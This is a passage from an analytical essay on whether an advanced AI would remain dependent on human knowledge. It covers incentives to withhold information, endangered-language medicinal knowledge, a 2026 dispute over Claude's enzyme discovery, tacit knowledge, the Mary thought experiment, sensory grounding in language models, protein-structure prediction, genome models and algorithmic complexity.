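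In a published comment, *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, Goldfarb objects that knowledge could just as well move the other way. A franchise's headquarters knows a lot about marketing and supply chains, but a restaurant owner with a good AI might no longer need headquarters. This is a serious objection to the forecast that power will centralise, but it does less to support the case for human knowledge, because in Goldfarb's account AI still supplies what only certain people used to know. It supports that case only if the restaurant owner keeps what she knows to herself, so that no single system holds everything.

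Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that some knowledge will be hard to centralise, including highly individual tastes and rare cases with little data, and that privacy law may keep some data separate. They expect these exceptions to cover a shrinking share of the economy. Their best examples, though, are chains that sell standard goods through tills, which already record every transaction digitally. A repair workshop with one regular customer and an unpredictable lathe produces far fewer digital records.

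### Reasons to keep quiet

Hayek's remark about active cooperation raises a difficulty that better recording technology does not remove. People often gain from knowing what others do not, so they have a reason to keep it to themselves. The shipper who tells everyone about the half-empty steamers will soon have competitors. The essay in Understanding AI adds that defence contractors are unlikely to share what they know about making weapons with an AI that is trying to build an army. That example is weaker for contractors' files, which are already records and which an AI might steal, than for what their engineers have never written down, which is safer.

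People can also answer falsely. Suppose a machine stands idle on 40 days in every 100, and the factory manager expects a higher production target if she admits it. She admits it on 20 of those days and says the machine was busy on the other 80 days. A planner who hears "busy" should think there is a 25 per cent chance that the machine was idle, because 20 of those 80 reports are false. If she says "busy" every day, the chance stays at 40 per cent and her reports are worthless for every decision. She still knows the answer, but the planner has given her a reason to hide it. An AI could pay for honest answers, or check a sample and penalise lies, but it would have to count those costs when comparing her reports with a meter on the machine.

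Even an honest answer can go out of date. If a fact about a place has a 2 per cent chance of changing each day, an interview that records it has about a 55 per cent chance of still being accurate after 30 days and about a 16 per cent chance after 90. A single effort to record everything would therefore be useful for a few weeks for stock levels and staff rotas, but it might be useful for ever for the name of a plant or the story of a flood in 1953.

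### Knowledge that only one language carries

Traditional medicine shows how much long-lasting knowledge may depend on a few people. Rodrigo Cámara-Leret and Jordi Bascompte (2021), in *Language extinction triggers the loss of unique medicinal knowledge*, examined 12,495 medicinal uses of plants reported in 236 Indigenous languages of North America, north-western Amazonia and New Guinea. They defined a use as a plant species paired with the kind of ailment it treats. More than 75 per cent of the uses were known in only one language. Most of the languages were under threat, though most of the plants with such uses were not.

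Cámara-Leret and Bascompte drew on published research, so the uses in their data were already written down, and an aggregate system could learn about them without access to a speaker. The study therefore did not count unrecorded facts, though people sometimes cite it as if it had. Patchy recording may have raised the 75 per cent figure, because a remedy that two peoples use counts as unique if researchers asked only one of them. A reported use also does not prove that the plant works. The study is still alarming, because if the recorded remedies of neighbouring languages overlap so little, losing a language that nobody has studied probably means losing remedies that nobody else could supply.

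AI training data cover most of these languages badly or not at all. *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion in the NLP World* (Joshi, Santy and colleagues, 2020) sorted about 2,500 languages by the data available for language technology. It placed 88 per cent in the group with almost no data and only seven languages, including English, in the group with the most. Collections have grown since. *FineWeb2* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2025) gathered web text in more than 1,000 languages, though often very little of it, and people speak roughly 7,000. An oral language may have almost no text to collect. This is good evidence that the records premise is false today, but weaker evidence about an advanced AI, which might learn a language as a field linguist does, by spending time with its speakers, as long as there are still speakers.

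### Who discovered the enzymes?

A dispute in September 2026 shows how hard it can be to tell whether an AI worked something out or got it from a person. On 23 September the AI company Anthropic announced that its model Claude had discovered a new enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. The company's preprint, *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, by Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, describes a search through 1.9 billion clusters of proteins for reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Claude picked out a family of them whose gene sits beside a partner gene and a row of repeated DNA units, each about 200 letters long. The arrangement resembles CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that biologists adapted for editing genes. The preprint reports that Claude noticed the repeats by reading the DNA itself. Anthropic said its researchers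 only gave the initial instructions and carried out the laboratory experiments, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*.

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said he had found these enzymes in 2022 and that his group had identified the associated RNA molecules more than a year before the announcement. He had not published the results, but he had worked with Anthropic's models for three years and had uploaded drafts of his thesis and of a paper on the enzymes. The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал* also reports Anthropic's reply that it knew of no earlier publication describing the system, that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations, and that its molecular biology team had no access to them.

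Rodríguez Mestre acknowledges that he cannot prove his data played any part. In elDiarioAR's *Un biólogo español también sospecha que la IA le robó sus ideas*, he says it is more likely that Anthropic's scientists already knew about the sequences and steered the AI towards them.

If Anthropic's account is right, the case supports the inference premise. The published literature did not include what the Copenhagen group knew, but a system that looked closely enough at public data could find the same pattern without them. Infobae's *Una IA encontró algo nuevo dentro de un virus* (2026) reports evidence that this was at least possible. The genome of one of the viruses had been public since 2021, in a paper that identified the enzyme but did not mention the repeats or the partner gene. Anthropic gave the relevant DNA to seven of its models, and when the sequence was in the prompt, the four most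 capable spotted the repeats in at least 90 per cent of attempts. One model's rate fell to 32 per cent when it had the same data in files, along with a set of analysis tools; it often did not read a long enough stretch to see a repeat. Anthropic ran this test itself, and the test cannot show how Claude noticed the repeats in the original search. A team with members from Stanford provides more independent support. They used a model trained only on DNA, which cannot have learned from a thesis, and found similar repeats beside another family of enzymes.

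If Claude did draw on the Danish drafts, a person supplied the discovery, and the company's claim of independence is false. But the repeats were in a public genome, so that person would have saved the system work by telling it where to look, and would not have given it an unrecorded fact. If Anthropic's scientists steered the search instead, they too contributed human judgement about where to look. Whichever account is true, the system also depended on earlier human observation. Researchers had isolated the virus on American pig farms and sequenced it, and others had measured RNA during an infection in a 2022 experiment that both groups later analysed.

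The Copenhagen group may know something that the public genome does not establish. Perfil's *Claude encontró una estructura genética de función desconocida en ciertos virus* reports that Anthropic's experiments confirmed that the repeats produce small RNA molecules, but not that the enzyme works or uses those molecules to make DNA. Rodríguez Mestre says that the systems are retrons, which do make DNA from an RNA template. If his group has laboratory evidence for this, it has information that Anthropic had not obtained. He is now moving his work to open-source models and urging other scientists to look for alternatives. Whether or not his suspicion is correct, scientists will share fewer ideas with an AI company that they suspect of taking them.

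### Sensors, interviews and recorded work

Defenders of the redundancy argument can reply that all these gaps are temporary, because an advanced AI could put sensors everywhere, interview everyone and record people at work. This is a good answer for many facts. A meter on the factory's machine can continuously record when it is running, without relying on anyone to report it honestly. But the meter is less help in explaining why the machine is idle. The operator may be at a funeral, or the manager may be keeping the machine free for an order she hopes to win. Her emails and phone calls might reveal her reason, but people who know they are being monitored can discuss delicate matters elsewhere.

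Interviews could record much of the rest. Interviewing eight billion people for a hundred hours each would take 800 billion hours. Human interviewers could not do that, but an AI that can hold millions of conversations at once perhaps could. Most of the burden would fall on the people interviewed, who would each give two and a half working weeks. That is not an absurd amount of time to spend recording most of what humanity could say about its past.

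An AI that interviewed people would still miss things, because people can't list everything they know. A farmer may not think to mention that a corner of his land floods until someone proposes building a barn there. The AI could ask him then and would probably get the answer, but if it has to keep going back to him, he is not redundant. Interviews therefore support the redundancy argument only in cases where the AI can eventually stop asking.

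People could eventually run out of existing knowledge to tell an AI, such as what an old woman knows about treating fevers with leaves. But facts that only she remembers are lost when she dies, and no later improvement in AI will recover those that left no trace. People also learn new things every day, such as what a factory's buyer learned this morning. Sensors and recordings can increasingly capture this kind of knowledge too, but people keep an advantage wherever they notice something first and monitoring them would be expensive.

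The flow also has a weakness, because much of it is about people and is useful only to an AI that deals with them. Hayek's shipper profits from knowing about half-empty steamers because other people want goods moved. An AI that served human customers, traded with them or tried to outmanoeuvre them would constantly need such facts. An AI that wanted only to run machines in a desert would find the gossip of a port new every day, but would not act on it. It would need to know about ore, heat and worn bearings, which it could measure for itself.

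## Do skill and experience hold knowledge that cannot be written down?

Anyone who hopes that skill or experience will keep people informative faces a dilemma. If a violin maker can explain how she thins a plate of spruce, someone can record the explanation, and an aggregate system that has the recording no longer needs her to provide it. If she cannot explain it, she seems to have nothing to give the system.

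The first half leaves out the many things people could say but have never recorded, such as which corner of a field floods. The second half holds only if people pass on knowledge solely by stating it. But the violin maker can let an apprentice watch, correct his grip, or pick the better of two pieces of wood without being able to say why it is better. The doctors in the bleeding study likewise revealed something about their patients each time they decided to admit one, whether or not they could have given their reasons. It is harder to say whether the violin maker still has anything to offer once a machine has watched her work.

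### Knowing more than one can tell

"We can know more than we can tell," wrote the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966). People recognise a friend's face in a crowd, for example, but can barely describe how they do it. Another of his examples was cycling. A rider who is leaning at an angle θ and moving at speed v stays balanced in a turn of radius

r = v² / (g tan θ),

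where g is the acceleration due to gravity. With a lean of 5 degrees, the radius is about 29 metres at 5 metres per second and about 117 metres at twice that speed. Few cyclists know this formula, and it would not save a beginner from falling over, because nobody can do the calculation in time.

Engineers have built robots that balance on bicycles. Programs learned to recognise faces in a different way, from photographs that people had labelled with names, so nobody had to supply the rule. Polanyi was right that much human knowledge is hard to put into words, but a machine may still be able to acquire it.

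### A laser that the papers could not teach

The classic study of tacit knowledge in science concerns a gas laser that a Canadian defence laboratory announced in 1970. In *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) reported on seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to. Anyone who had already built the simplest version could make another in a few days. But several people had tried to build the laser from written sources alone, and nobody Collins spoke to had succeeded that way. The laboratories that succeeded had visited a working laser, telephoned people who had built one, or hired someone with experience. Even after a visit, the first attempt often failed.

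In Physics Today's *Q&A*, Collins describes one thing the visitors picked up. People who worked from a circuit diagram naturally left a heavy capacitor on the bench, so the lead from it to the top electrode was too long. A long lead has a high inductance, so it resists rapid changes in current, and the laser would not work. People who had visited another laboratory built a frame that held the capacitor close to the electrode.

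This information fits into one sentence, but builders who did not realise that the length of the lead mattered had no reason to write it down. They still passed it on by letting visitors look. The second half of the dilemma is therefore false in this case. The first half soon came to apply, however, because the sentence is now in print and nobody has to visit a laboratory to learn it.

Some of what the experts did say was misleading. One laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the electrodes had to be machined very precisely. A laboratory that tried this could not do it. Another filed its electrodes roughly to shape, an American one used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both succeeded completely. An AI could have corrected the experts' mistake by experimenting, but if it had relied on interviews, it would have recorded the mistake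 along with their knowledge.

The study is weaker evidence for unwritable knowledge than it may seem. A member of the Canadian laboratory admitted that published articles contained "never enough to enable anyone else to do it", so some of the missing information was held back. Collins also acknowledged that a laboratory might reinvent the laser without reading anything. A British laboratory and a French one were no more than six months behind the Canadians in building a more advanced version. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and an AI with a workshop could afford many failures at that price.

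Collins's 1985 book *Changing Order*, as quoted on *Collins*, a web page about his work, reports that nobody succeeded in building the laser when their informant was a middleman who had not built one himself. An AI that only reads and talks is such a middleman, even if it has read every paper on the device. Delays can also last much longer than they did with the laser. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2000) reports that Western scientists took about twenty years to repeat Russian measurements of how slowly vibrations die away in sapphire, partly because they lacked tacit knowledge that the Russians had.

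### Bodies and communities

In a later book, *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), Collins distinguished knowledge that simply hasn't been written down from knowledge that depends on having a body or on belonging to a community. The short lead was of the first kind. Balance on a bicycle depends on the body, although the robots show that the body need not be human. Knowledge that belongs to a community, such as how close to stand to a stranger or when a joke at a funeral is welcome, is harder to collect. Taber (2013) explains in a review that Collins locates it in society as a whole and compares individuals to parasites that feed on it. No member could list all the community's customs, so interviewing one member would not be enough.

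Collins argued in his laser study that even algebra rests on tacit rules that may be impossible to formulate. Pupils learn that x means the same in chalk as in ballpoint but may stand for a different number in the next problem. Language models now use such symbols competently, having learned from vast numbers of examples without a list of these rules. So even if nobody can formulate a rule, a system may be able to learn it from records of people following it. As customs change, though, it would have to keep learning from the community.

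### Can words teach laboratory work?

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of whether language models help beginners with practical tasks. 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to work through five biology tasks without human guidance. One group could use the internet but no AI tools, and the other could also use the leading language models of mid-2025. The main outcome was completing a core sequence of three tasks. Four of the 77 people with language models completed it (5.2 per cent), as did 5 of the 76 without them (6.6 per cent), a difference that could easily be due to chance.

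So few people finished that a real benefit could have gone undetected. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40 and 19 per cent in the two groups. The group with language models did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. In growing cells, for example, 69 per cent succeeded, compared with 55 per cent in the other group, though the difference was not quite statistically significant. Newer models might also help more.

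The trial measured how well models teach people, not how well a machine could do the work itself, but two of its findings bear on the dilemma. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any language model, which suggests that video conveys things that text leaves out. More than half of the people without language models learned to grow cells, which the researchers had expected to be hard to learn without a mentor. Some knowledge that seems to require personal contact is evidently already in recordings.

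### Learning by watching, trying and asking

A robot can learn a skill from demonstration without anyone describing it. A person performs the task or guides the robot's arm, and a program learns to predict the next movement from sensor readings. The main difficulty is that a small error can put the robot in a position the demonstration didn't cover. If this happens on 1 per cent of steps, the robot has about a 37 per cent chance of completing 100 steps without such an error. The usual remedy is for the person to take over and show the robot how to recover. The person therefore has to stay involved after the first demonstration, though each correction makes it less likely that another will be needed.

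Film also leaves out pressure, temperature and smell. *Beyond Omni* (2026) observes that robot systems built on language models still rely mostly on basic senses such as vision and hearing. The paper describes a model trained on a million samples from eight kinds of sensor, which outperformed specialised models on most tests. A machine could eventually detect how hard the violin maker presses as well as where she cuts.

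Learning by trial and error needs no demonstrator, but it needs a way to recognise success. This is easy when building a laser, which either works or doesn't. A robot that makes violins can measure the sound, but to find out whether players will like the tone, it must ask them or learn to predict their judgements from past ones.

People can supply such judgements without being able to explain them. Suppose a leather buyer sorts hides into good and bad by a rule she cannot state. An AI has a list of N possible rules, one of which is hers, and she applies it without mistakes. A standard result in learning theory covers what happens if the AI sees her verdicts on m randomly chosen hides and adopts any rule that fits them all. With probability at least 1 − δ, the adopted rule will be wrong about at most a fraction ε of similar hides, as long as

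m ≥ (ln N + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

If there are a million possible rules, 337 hides are enough to give 95 per cent confidence that the AI will misjudge at most 5 per cent of similar hides. She might sort that many in an afternoon, and afterwards she would have little to add about hides of the same kind. Real buyers are less consistent, and their rules may not be among the million, so the AI would usually need more examples. The guarantee also lapses if a new tannery or a cattle disease produces hides unlike those she sorted, and the AI would then have to ask her again.

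### What does Mary learn?

Experience may be different from skill. In 1982 the philosopher Frank Jackson imagined Mary, a brilliant scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room. From books and a black-and-white television, she has learned every physical fact about colour, including how light affects the eye and what happens in the brain when people see red. Then she leaves the room and sees a ripe tomato. Jackson argued that she learns something new, namely what it is like to see red. Because she already knew all the physical facts, he concluded that some facts are not physical.

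If Jackson was right, an AI that has never had the experience lacks a fact about it, however much it has read. But people could not tell it that fact. If words could convey what red is like, Mary would have known before she left the room. A camera might not help, because it measures light and Mary already knew about the measurements. The AI would have to experience colour itself, and it is unclear whether a machine can. On Jackson's view, the second half of the dilemma holds for experience, because people have no way to pass on what they know and an AI may lack.

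David Lewis and Laurence Nemirow replied that Mary gains abilities, such as recognising red by sight, remembering it and imagining it, but learns no fact. On this view, an AI in her position would lack abilities rather than information. A system with a camera already has some of these abilities, since it can pick out red objects. One objection is that someone looking at an unusual shade seems to know what seeing it is like, even if she could never recall or recognise it again. Abilities may therefore be only part of what Mary gains.

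Other philosophers think that Mary learns an old fact in a new way. Someone who has read everything about Samuel Clemens may meet a man introduced as Mark Twain without realising that they are the same person. Similarly, Mary already knew about the brain state but had never thought of it as "this colour". On this view an AI lacks no facts, though it may struggle to match its description of a brain state with the experience people describe. People can help by saying what they see while instruments record their brains, but once the AI has learned the match it no longer needs their help.

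Jackson later gave up the argument, but even if it was right, the missing fact would be of limited use. Mary already knew everything physical, including what people say and do when they see red, so learning what red looks like could not improve her predictions of their behavior. By Blackwell's standard, the fact could be valuable only in decisions where the feeling matters and the physical facts do not determine what it is like. A system might face such decisions if its goals included reducing people's suffering, but not if they concerned only what people did.

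### What words convey about colour

Real readers know much less physics than Mary, but they can learn a surprising amount about colour from language alone. The intuition that a blind person could learn that marigolds are yellow without really understanding colour goes back to the philosopher John Locke, according to the National Eye Institute's *Blind people can't see color* (2021). Kim, Aheimer and colleagues (2021) tested this idea in *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults* and found that people born blind understand colour much as sighted people do. They know, for example, that two bananas are likely to be the same colour, and why.

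Some of this understanding may come from sentences that don't describe colours. *Implicit Communication of Word Meaning Through Co-occurrence*, by van Paridon and Lupyan, reanalysed data in which 12 people born blind and 20 sighted people had rated colour words on scales such as cold to hot and unripe to ripe. The two groups gave very similar ratings, although the blind participants agreed less with one another. A simple program that had learned only which words occur in similar contexts in fiction predicted the ratings of both groups.

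The researchers then deleted parts of the text and retrained the program. Removing every sentence that contained both a colour word and a word from the scales, such as "blue" and "cold", made no measurable difference to the predictions. They got substantially worse when the researchers removed sentences containing a word that links the two, such as "ice". Likewise, the association between "yellow" and "ripe" comes largely through "banana". The program could learn that yellow is a ripe colour without anyone writing it down, which supports the inference premise.

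However, language leaves gaps. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* describes an experiment in which blind and sighted people agreed that elephants are larger than bears, but only the sighted people judged bears larger than cows. Experience in one sense also does not automatically carry over to another. *Emulating sensation by bridging neuromorphic computing and multisensory integration* describes five children who had little or no sight until they were between 8 and 17. After treatment, they could tell objects apart by sight but could not match what they saw with the objects they already knew.

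### Language models and the senses

Language models show a similar but larger gap. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared four models' ratings of about 4,400 words with those of thousands of people. Some ratings covered general qualities, such as how pleasant or exciting a word is. Others covered how strongly people experience the thing through each sense, or through movements of each part of the body. In 16 of 28 comparisons for the general qualities, a model agreed with individual people about as well as people agreed with each other. The same was true in 4 of 24 comparisons for the senses and only 2 of 20 for movement.

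GPT-4, which was trained on images as well as text, had all six successes for the senses and movement. It beat the text-only GPT-3.5 by the most on features related to vision. But GPT-4 was also a better model in other ways, so this comparison alone does not prove that images made the difference. *Grounded Concreteness* (Roy, Wang and MacLellan, 2026) provides a fairer test because it compares versions of the same Llama models with and without visual training. When asked how concrete words are, the versions with visual training gave answers closer to people's, even though the prompts contained no pictures. However, Qiu and co-authors (2025) found that structured, human-like concepts can emerge from predicting text alone, so visual training may refine such concepts more than it creates them.

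Asking people can also close much of the gap. In *How does fine-tuning improve sensorimotor representations in large language models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o-mini on people's sensory and movement ratings of 2,358 English words. The model's agreement with people about which pairs of words are similar rose from 0.19 to 0.72, where 1 is perfect agreement. Training on Dutch ratings raised the English score to 0.58, so much of what the model learned did not depend on the language. Taste improved least. The people who rated the words could not have described the feel of velvet or the smell of rain any better than anyone else, but their ratings carried useful information about both, and once the model had learned from them, it needed less from the next person.

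More recent models still differ from people when the prompt doesn't specify what to consider. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) prompted 21 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, to list whatever came to mind for abstract words such as "justice". Compared with people, the models listed more word associations and fewer emotions and inner states. The best model's correlation with people was 0.37, whereas the expected correlation between two groups of people was about 0.97. Larger models were not reliably better. When the researchers instead requested ratings of how strongly words relate to emotion, touch and so on, the best model reached 0.76, compared with a human ceiling of about 0.89. The models evidently had much of the information but didn't use it unless the prompt asked for it directly.

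All these studies measure how closely a model resembles people, but an AI could know what people would answer without answering that way itself. The studies are better evidence about what today's text and images convey than about what an advanced AI could find out. Taste and smell look like the largest remaining gaps. In *FoodSense* (2026), the best model's predictions of how food in photographs would taste, smell, feel and sound correlated at only 0.37 with people's ratings. A chemical sensor could measure how much salt is in a soup, which a photograph cannot show.

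### Using a feeling one has never had

A doctor who has never had a kidney stone can treat one without knowing what the pain is like, because the patient can say where it hurts and whether it is getting worse. An AI could use the patient's answers in the same way, so the question of what Mary learns matters less in practice than it first appears. Matuschak suggests in *What kinds of learning will be valuable* that people will still be able to report things an AI cannot perceive, such as how their gut reacts to a proposal. Such reports are easy to record but soon go out of date, so the AI has to keep asking unless instruments can read the feeling from the body.

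Matuschak also points out that people doing complex work often have a vague feel for what to try next before they can explain it. An AI that relied only on explicit instructions would be no help until they understood the problem well, but an AI could also watch what they try and which attempts they abandon. The violin maker can teach a machine this way without explaining anything. She then gives up her advantage on the instruments she already knows how to make, but keeps it, at least for a while, when she is working out how to make a kind she has never made.

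## What can only be learned from living things?

People also carry information they have never learned. Almost every cell in the violin maker's body holds about six billion letters of DNA, none of which she could recite. Nobody has mapped the network her brain cells form. If an aggregate system cannot work such things out from existing records, the inference premise is false for them, even if people have nothing left to tell it.

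Genomes are hard to work out because they are the outcome of a very long search. Proteins, which carry out most of a cell's functions, are chains built from 20 common kinds of amino acid. A chain of 100 therefore has 20¹⁰⁰ possible sequences, or about 10¹³⁰, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. No computer could try them all, and living things have not tried them all. But over nearly four billion years, mutations have produced an enormous number of variants, and while the failures left almost no trace, the organisms alive today carry versions that worked.

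### What relatives reveal about a protein

A protein has to fold into a particular three-dimensional shape to do its job, and finding that shape in a laboratory can take years. Google DeepMind's program AlphaFold 2 can usually predict it in a few hours at most. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) reports the program's results in a blind test held in 2020. Its median error along the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, which is less than the width of a carbon atom (about 1.4 ångströms). The next best method had a median error of 2.8 ångströms.

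Much of this accuracy comes from the protein's relatives in other species. AlphaFold 2 lines up their sequences to find positions that change together. Suppose positions 12 and 57 touch in the folded protein. If a mutation puts a bulky amino acid at position 12, the protein may hold together only if a smaller one appears at position 57. These paired changes are a sign that the two positions are close together, and they can be seen only by comparing sequences from many species.

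Positions can also change in step by chance, so the number of relatives matters. Suppose a protein has 300 positions, each of which holds one of two amino acids at random in each species. Among 5 species, about 2,600 of the 44,850 pairs of positions would vary perfectly in step by accident, making it hard to identify the pairs that touch. Among 30 species, the chance of even one such accident is below 1 in 10,000. Real relatives share ancestors, so they provide less evidence than the same number of independent sequences. Jumper and colleagues found that accuracy drops substantially with fewer than about 30 related sequences, and that having more than about 100 brings only small gains.

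Many of the relatives belong to organisms that nobody has studied. The Scientist's *AlphaFold Can Now Predict Protein Complex Structures at Scale* reports that the biologist Martin Steinegger suggested using a database of proteins from metagenomics, in which researchers sequence whatever DNA they find in a sample, such as soil or seawater. People had to collect the samples but didn't need to know anything about the microbes in them.

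Some proteins evolve so fast that their relatives are hard to recognise, and "orphan" proteins have no known relatives. For fast-evolving proteins, it can help to look for more relatives. *Rapidly evolving aphid gall effector proteins exhibit saposin-like folds* reports that predictions for one aphid protein were about as accurate with 16 relatives as with all 197. Accuracy also levelled off at about 16 relatives for 100 proteins chosen at random from the same family. Biologists can often find that many by sequencing a group of closely related species.

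Orphan proteins need a different approach. *Lightweight MSA Design Advances Protein Folding From Evolutionary Embeddings* (2025) describes a program that improves AlphaFold's predictions by generating plausible relatives, using a language model trained on protein sequences. *SimpleFold* (2025) describes a program that makes predictions without relatives. On 77 orphan proteins, it beat AlphaFold 2 on one measure of accuracy and roughly equalled it on the others. But according to *Classifying Metamorphic versus Single-Fold Proteins with Statistical Learning and AlphaFold2* (2025), programs using a single sequence had still not reached AlphaFold 2's accuracy across proteins in general. Protein language models also depend on evolution, because they learn from the sequences it produced.

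Prediction now works very well for the simplest targets. *CASP16 protein monomer structure prediction assessment* reports that in the 2024 round of CASP, the blind test that AlphaFold 2 won in 2020, at least one entrant predicted the correct fold for each individual protein unit. *Boosting AlphaFold Protein Tertiary Structure Prediction through MSA Engineering* reports that one system's first choice had the correct fold for 82 of 84 units. But the test's organisers saw signs of a plateau in these results, and they count proteins with weak evolutionary information, such as those from viruses and parasites, among the critical weaknesses of current methods (CASP, 2026). RNA prediction has a similar problem. *Limits of deep-learning-based RNA prediction methods* found that all the tested methods that use related sequences tended to do better with more of them.

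At the next round, in Rome in November 2026, a Chinese team took several first places with a system that adds evolutionary information and chooses among the predictions of several programs, as Mao and Yang (2026) report in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*. General-purpose AI also needs such information. According to a summary of *Dream-Folding-Bench* (2026), by Zheng, Chen and colleagues, leading coding agents predict structures reasonably well when they can consult databases of sequences and structures, but much less accurately without them.

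This dependence may be temporary. A protein's shape follows from physics, so a powerful enough AI could in principle compute it from the sequence alone. Jumper and colleagues explain that such simulations have been intractable even for moderately large proteins. *Coevolution took us here, but it's not enough* (2026), an essay by a computational biologist who reviewed the AlphaFold 2 paper, argues that programs of this type have learned much more about protein genealogy than about physics. It cites a test in which researchers altered a protein so that bulky amino acids filled the pocket where ATP, a fuel molecule, normally sits. All four programs they tried still put ATP there.

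Proteins that people design from scratch are an important exception. They have no evolutionary history, yet AlphaFold often predicts their shapes well. According to the essay, related proteins mainly help the program search an enormous number of possible shapes, and designers choose simple shapes that are easy to find. Once the search is small enough, the program is good at recognising which shape is stable. A system with far more computing power might therefore manage the search for natural proteins without using their relatives.

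Even that system would need to know the sequence. Physics determines how an aphid's protein folds, but which proteins aphids have depends on billions of years of accidents. The inference premise is therefore much weaker for the list of proteins in nature than for their shapes.

### The DNA of 100,000 species

Genome models are trained directly on such lists. Evo 2 predicts the next letter of a DNA sequence much as a language model predicts the next word. Brixi, Durrant and colleagues report in *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* that they assembled a data set of more than 8.8 trillion letters and trained the larger version of the model on 9.3 trillion, so some sequences were repeated. The data came from over 128,000 genomes and over 100,000 species, according to Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code* (2025). In tests on variants of BRCA1,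 a gene linked to breast cancer, the model was more than 90 per cent accurate at telling harmless mutations from potentially dangerous ones.

Its developers also, in effect, tested the inference premise. For safety, they left out of its training data the viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells. Despite training on trillions of letters of DNA from the rest of life, the model predicted the DNA of those viruses poorly, and its scores had no correlation with how well mutated proteins from human viruses worked. A better reasoner might get further with the same data. In this case, anyone could fill the gap by adding the viruses' sequences from public databases, but that isn't possible for a species that dies out before anyone has sampled it.

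The model can also write DNA. Researchers trained it further on thousands of genomes similar to that of ΦX174, a virus that infects bacteria and has only 11 genes, and then had it design new genomes. Arc Institute's *Evo 2* (2026) reports that 16 of the 285 designs they tested produced working viruses. The other 94 per cent failed, and the researchers found out which designs worked by testing them on bacteria. They needed living cells for this, but the cells' usefulness did not depend on what anyone knew about them.

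All this information takes up little space. Each letter of DNA is one of four, so it needs two bits, and the 8.8 trillion letters of Evo 2's data set would fit into 2.2 terabytes, on one ordinary hard drive. Copying the sequences may take only an afternoon, although they took billions of years to evolve.

### Random, deep and irreducible

*AI Needs Us?* bases its case for people on the new knowledge they keep producing. In support, it argues that human life is too complex to compress or predict, a claim that mixes up several ideas.

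The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of symbols x is the length of the shortest program that makes a standard computer U print it:

K(x) = min { length(p) : U(p) = x }.

A string of a million ones has very low complexity because a short program can print it. A program that prints the results of a million coin tosses almost certainly has to contain the whole list, so their complexity is about a million bits. Most strings are like the coin tosses. Fewer than 1 in 500 strings of a given length have a description ten or more bits shorter than themselves, because there are too few shorter programs to describe the rest.

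Information can be hard to compress without being worth knowing. A list of coin tosses is as hard to compress as anything of its length, but by Blackwell's standard it is useful only for betting on those tosses.

The physicist Charles Bennett wanted a measure that would distinguish a human body from a gas, since an exact description of either might be very long. He proposed logical depth, the computing time needed to produce an object from its shortest description. *Correspondence and Independence of Numerical Evaluations of Algorithmic Information Measures* (2012) compares complexity to the size of a compressed file and logical depth to the time it takes to decompress it. A list of coin tosses has little depth because the program only has to copy it out.

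The simplest definition has a flaw. If the very shortest program takes a century and another program, one bit longer, takes a second, the object hardly deserves to count as deep. *Algorithmic statistics* (2016) gives an improved version that Bennett considered, which allows programs up to s bits longer than the shortest:

D_s(x) = min { time(p) : U(p) = x and length(p) ≤ K(x) + s }.

No general procedure can calculate the exact complexity or depth of something like a genome. *Randomness, Information, and Complexity* (2012) nevertheless describes life as presumably the prime example of great depth.

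The physicist Stephen Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if the only way to find its outcome is to run it step by step. A falling stone is reducible, because a formula gives its position after ten seconds without working through the first nine. Wolfram's favourite examples of irreducible processes are cellular automata, rows of cells that change colour by a simple rule. For some of these rules, nobody knows a faster way to find a distant row than to work out all the rows before it.

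| | Shortest description | Time to produce it from that description | Is there a shortcut? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A billion coin tosses | About a billion bits | Little more than the time to copy them out | No rule produced them, so the question does not arise |
| The first billion digits of π | A short program | Longer, though fast formulas keep it modest | In part: a formula gives a distant binary digit without the earlier ones |
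| A genome | Probably long, because it includes many accidents | Presumably enormous | Probably not for the evolution that produced it |

Logical depth comes closer than complexity to explaining why a living thing is hard to replace. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) reprints Bennett's summary of his "slow-growth law", under which no deterministic process can quickly make a deep object from shallow ones, and a process involving chance is very unlikely to. Someone who lost every copy of a genome could not quickly replace it by reasoning from simple materials.

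Depth is still not the same as value. If a computer scrambles a number by a fixed rule a trillion times, the result is presumably deep, but nobody has any use for it. The law also has a large exception that helps the redundancy argument. It concerns making deep objects from shallow ones, and a copy starts from an object that is already deep. *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility* (2011) mentions a version of depth measured relative to something one already has. Relative to one good copy of a genome, the next copy has almost no depth, so the difficulty of replacing a genome is a reason to keep a copy, but not to keep every organism that carries it.

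### Can anyone simulate people without people?

Dekan gives three reasons in *AI Needs Us?* why nobody could simulate people perfectly without real people: a life may have no description shorter than itself, societies are probably irreducible, and chaos makes them unpredictable. Each reason limits exact prediction, but a system used to learn about people may not need predictions nearly that exact.

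If nobody can compress a life, a full record of it will be long. That is a storage problem, and many useful facts about the person would still fit on one page. Irreducibility rules out shortcuts, but an AI could still run the same process on a faster machine. If it knew the rules and the starting state, it could simulate a year of a town's life in an hour.

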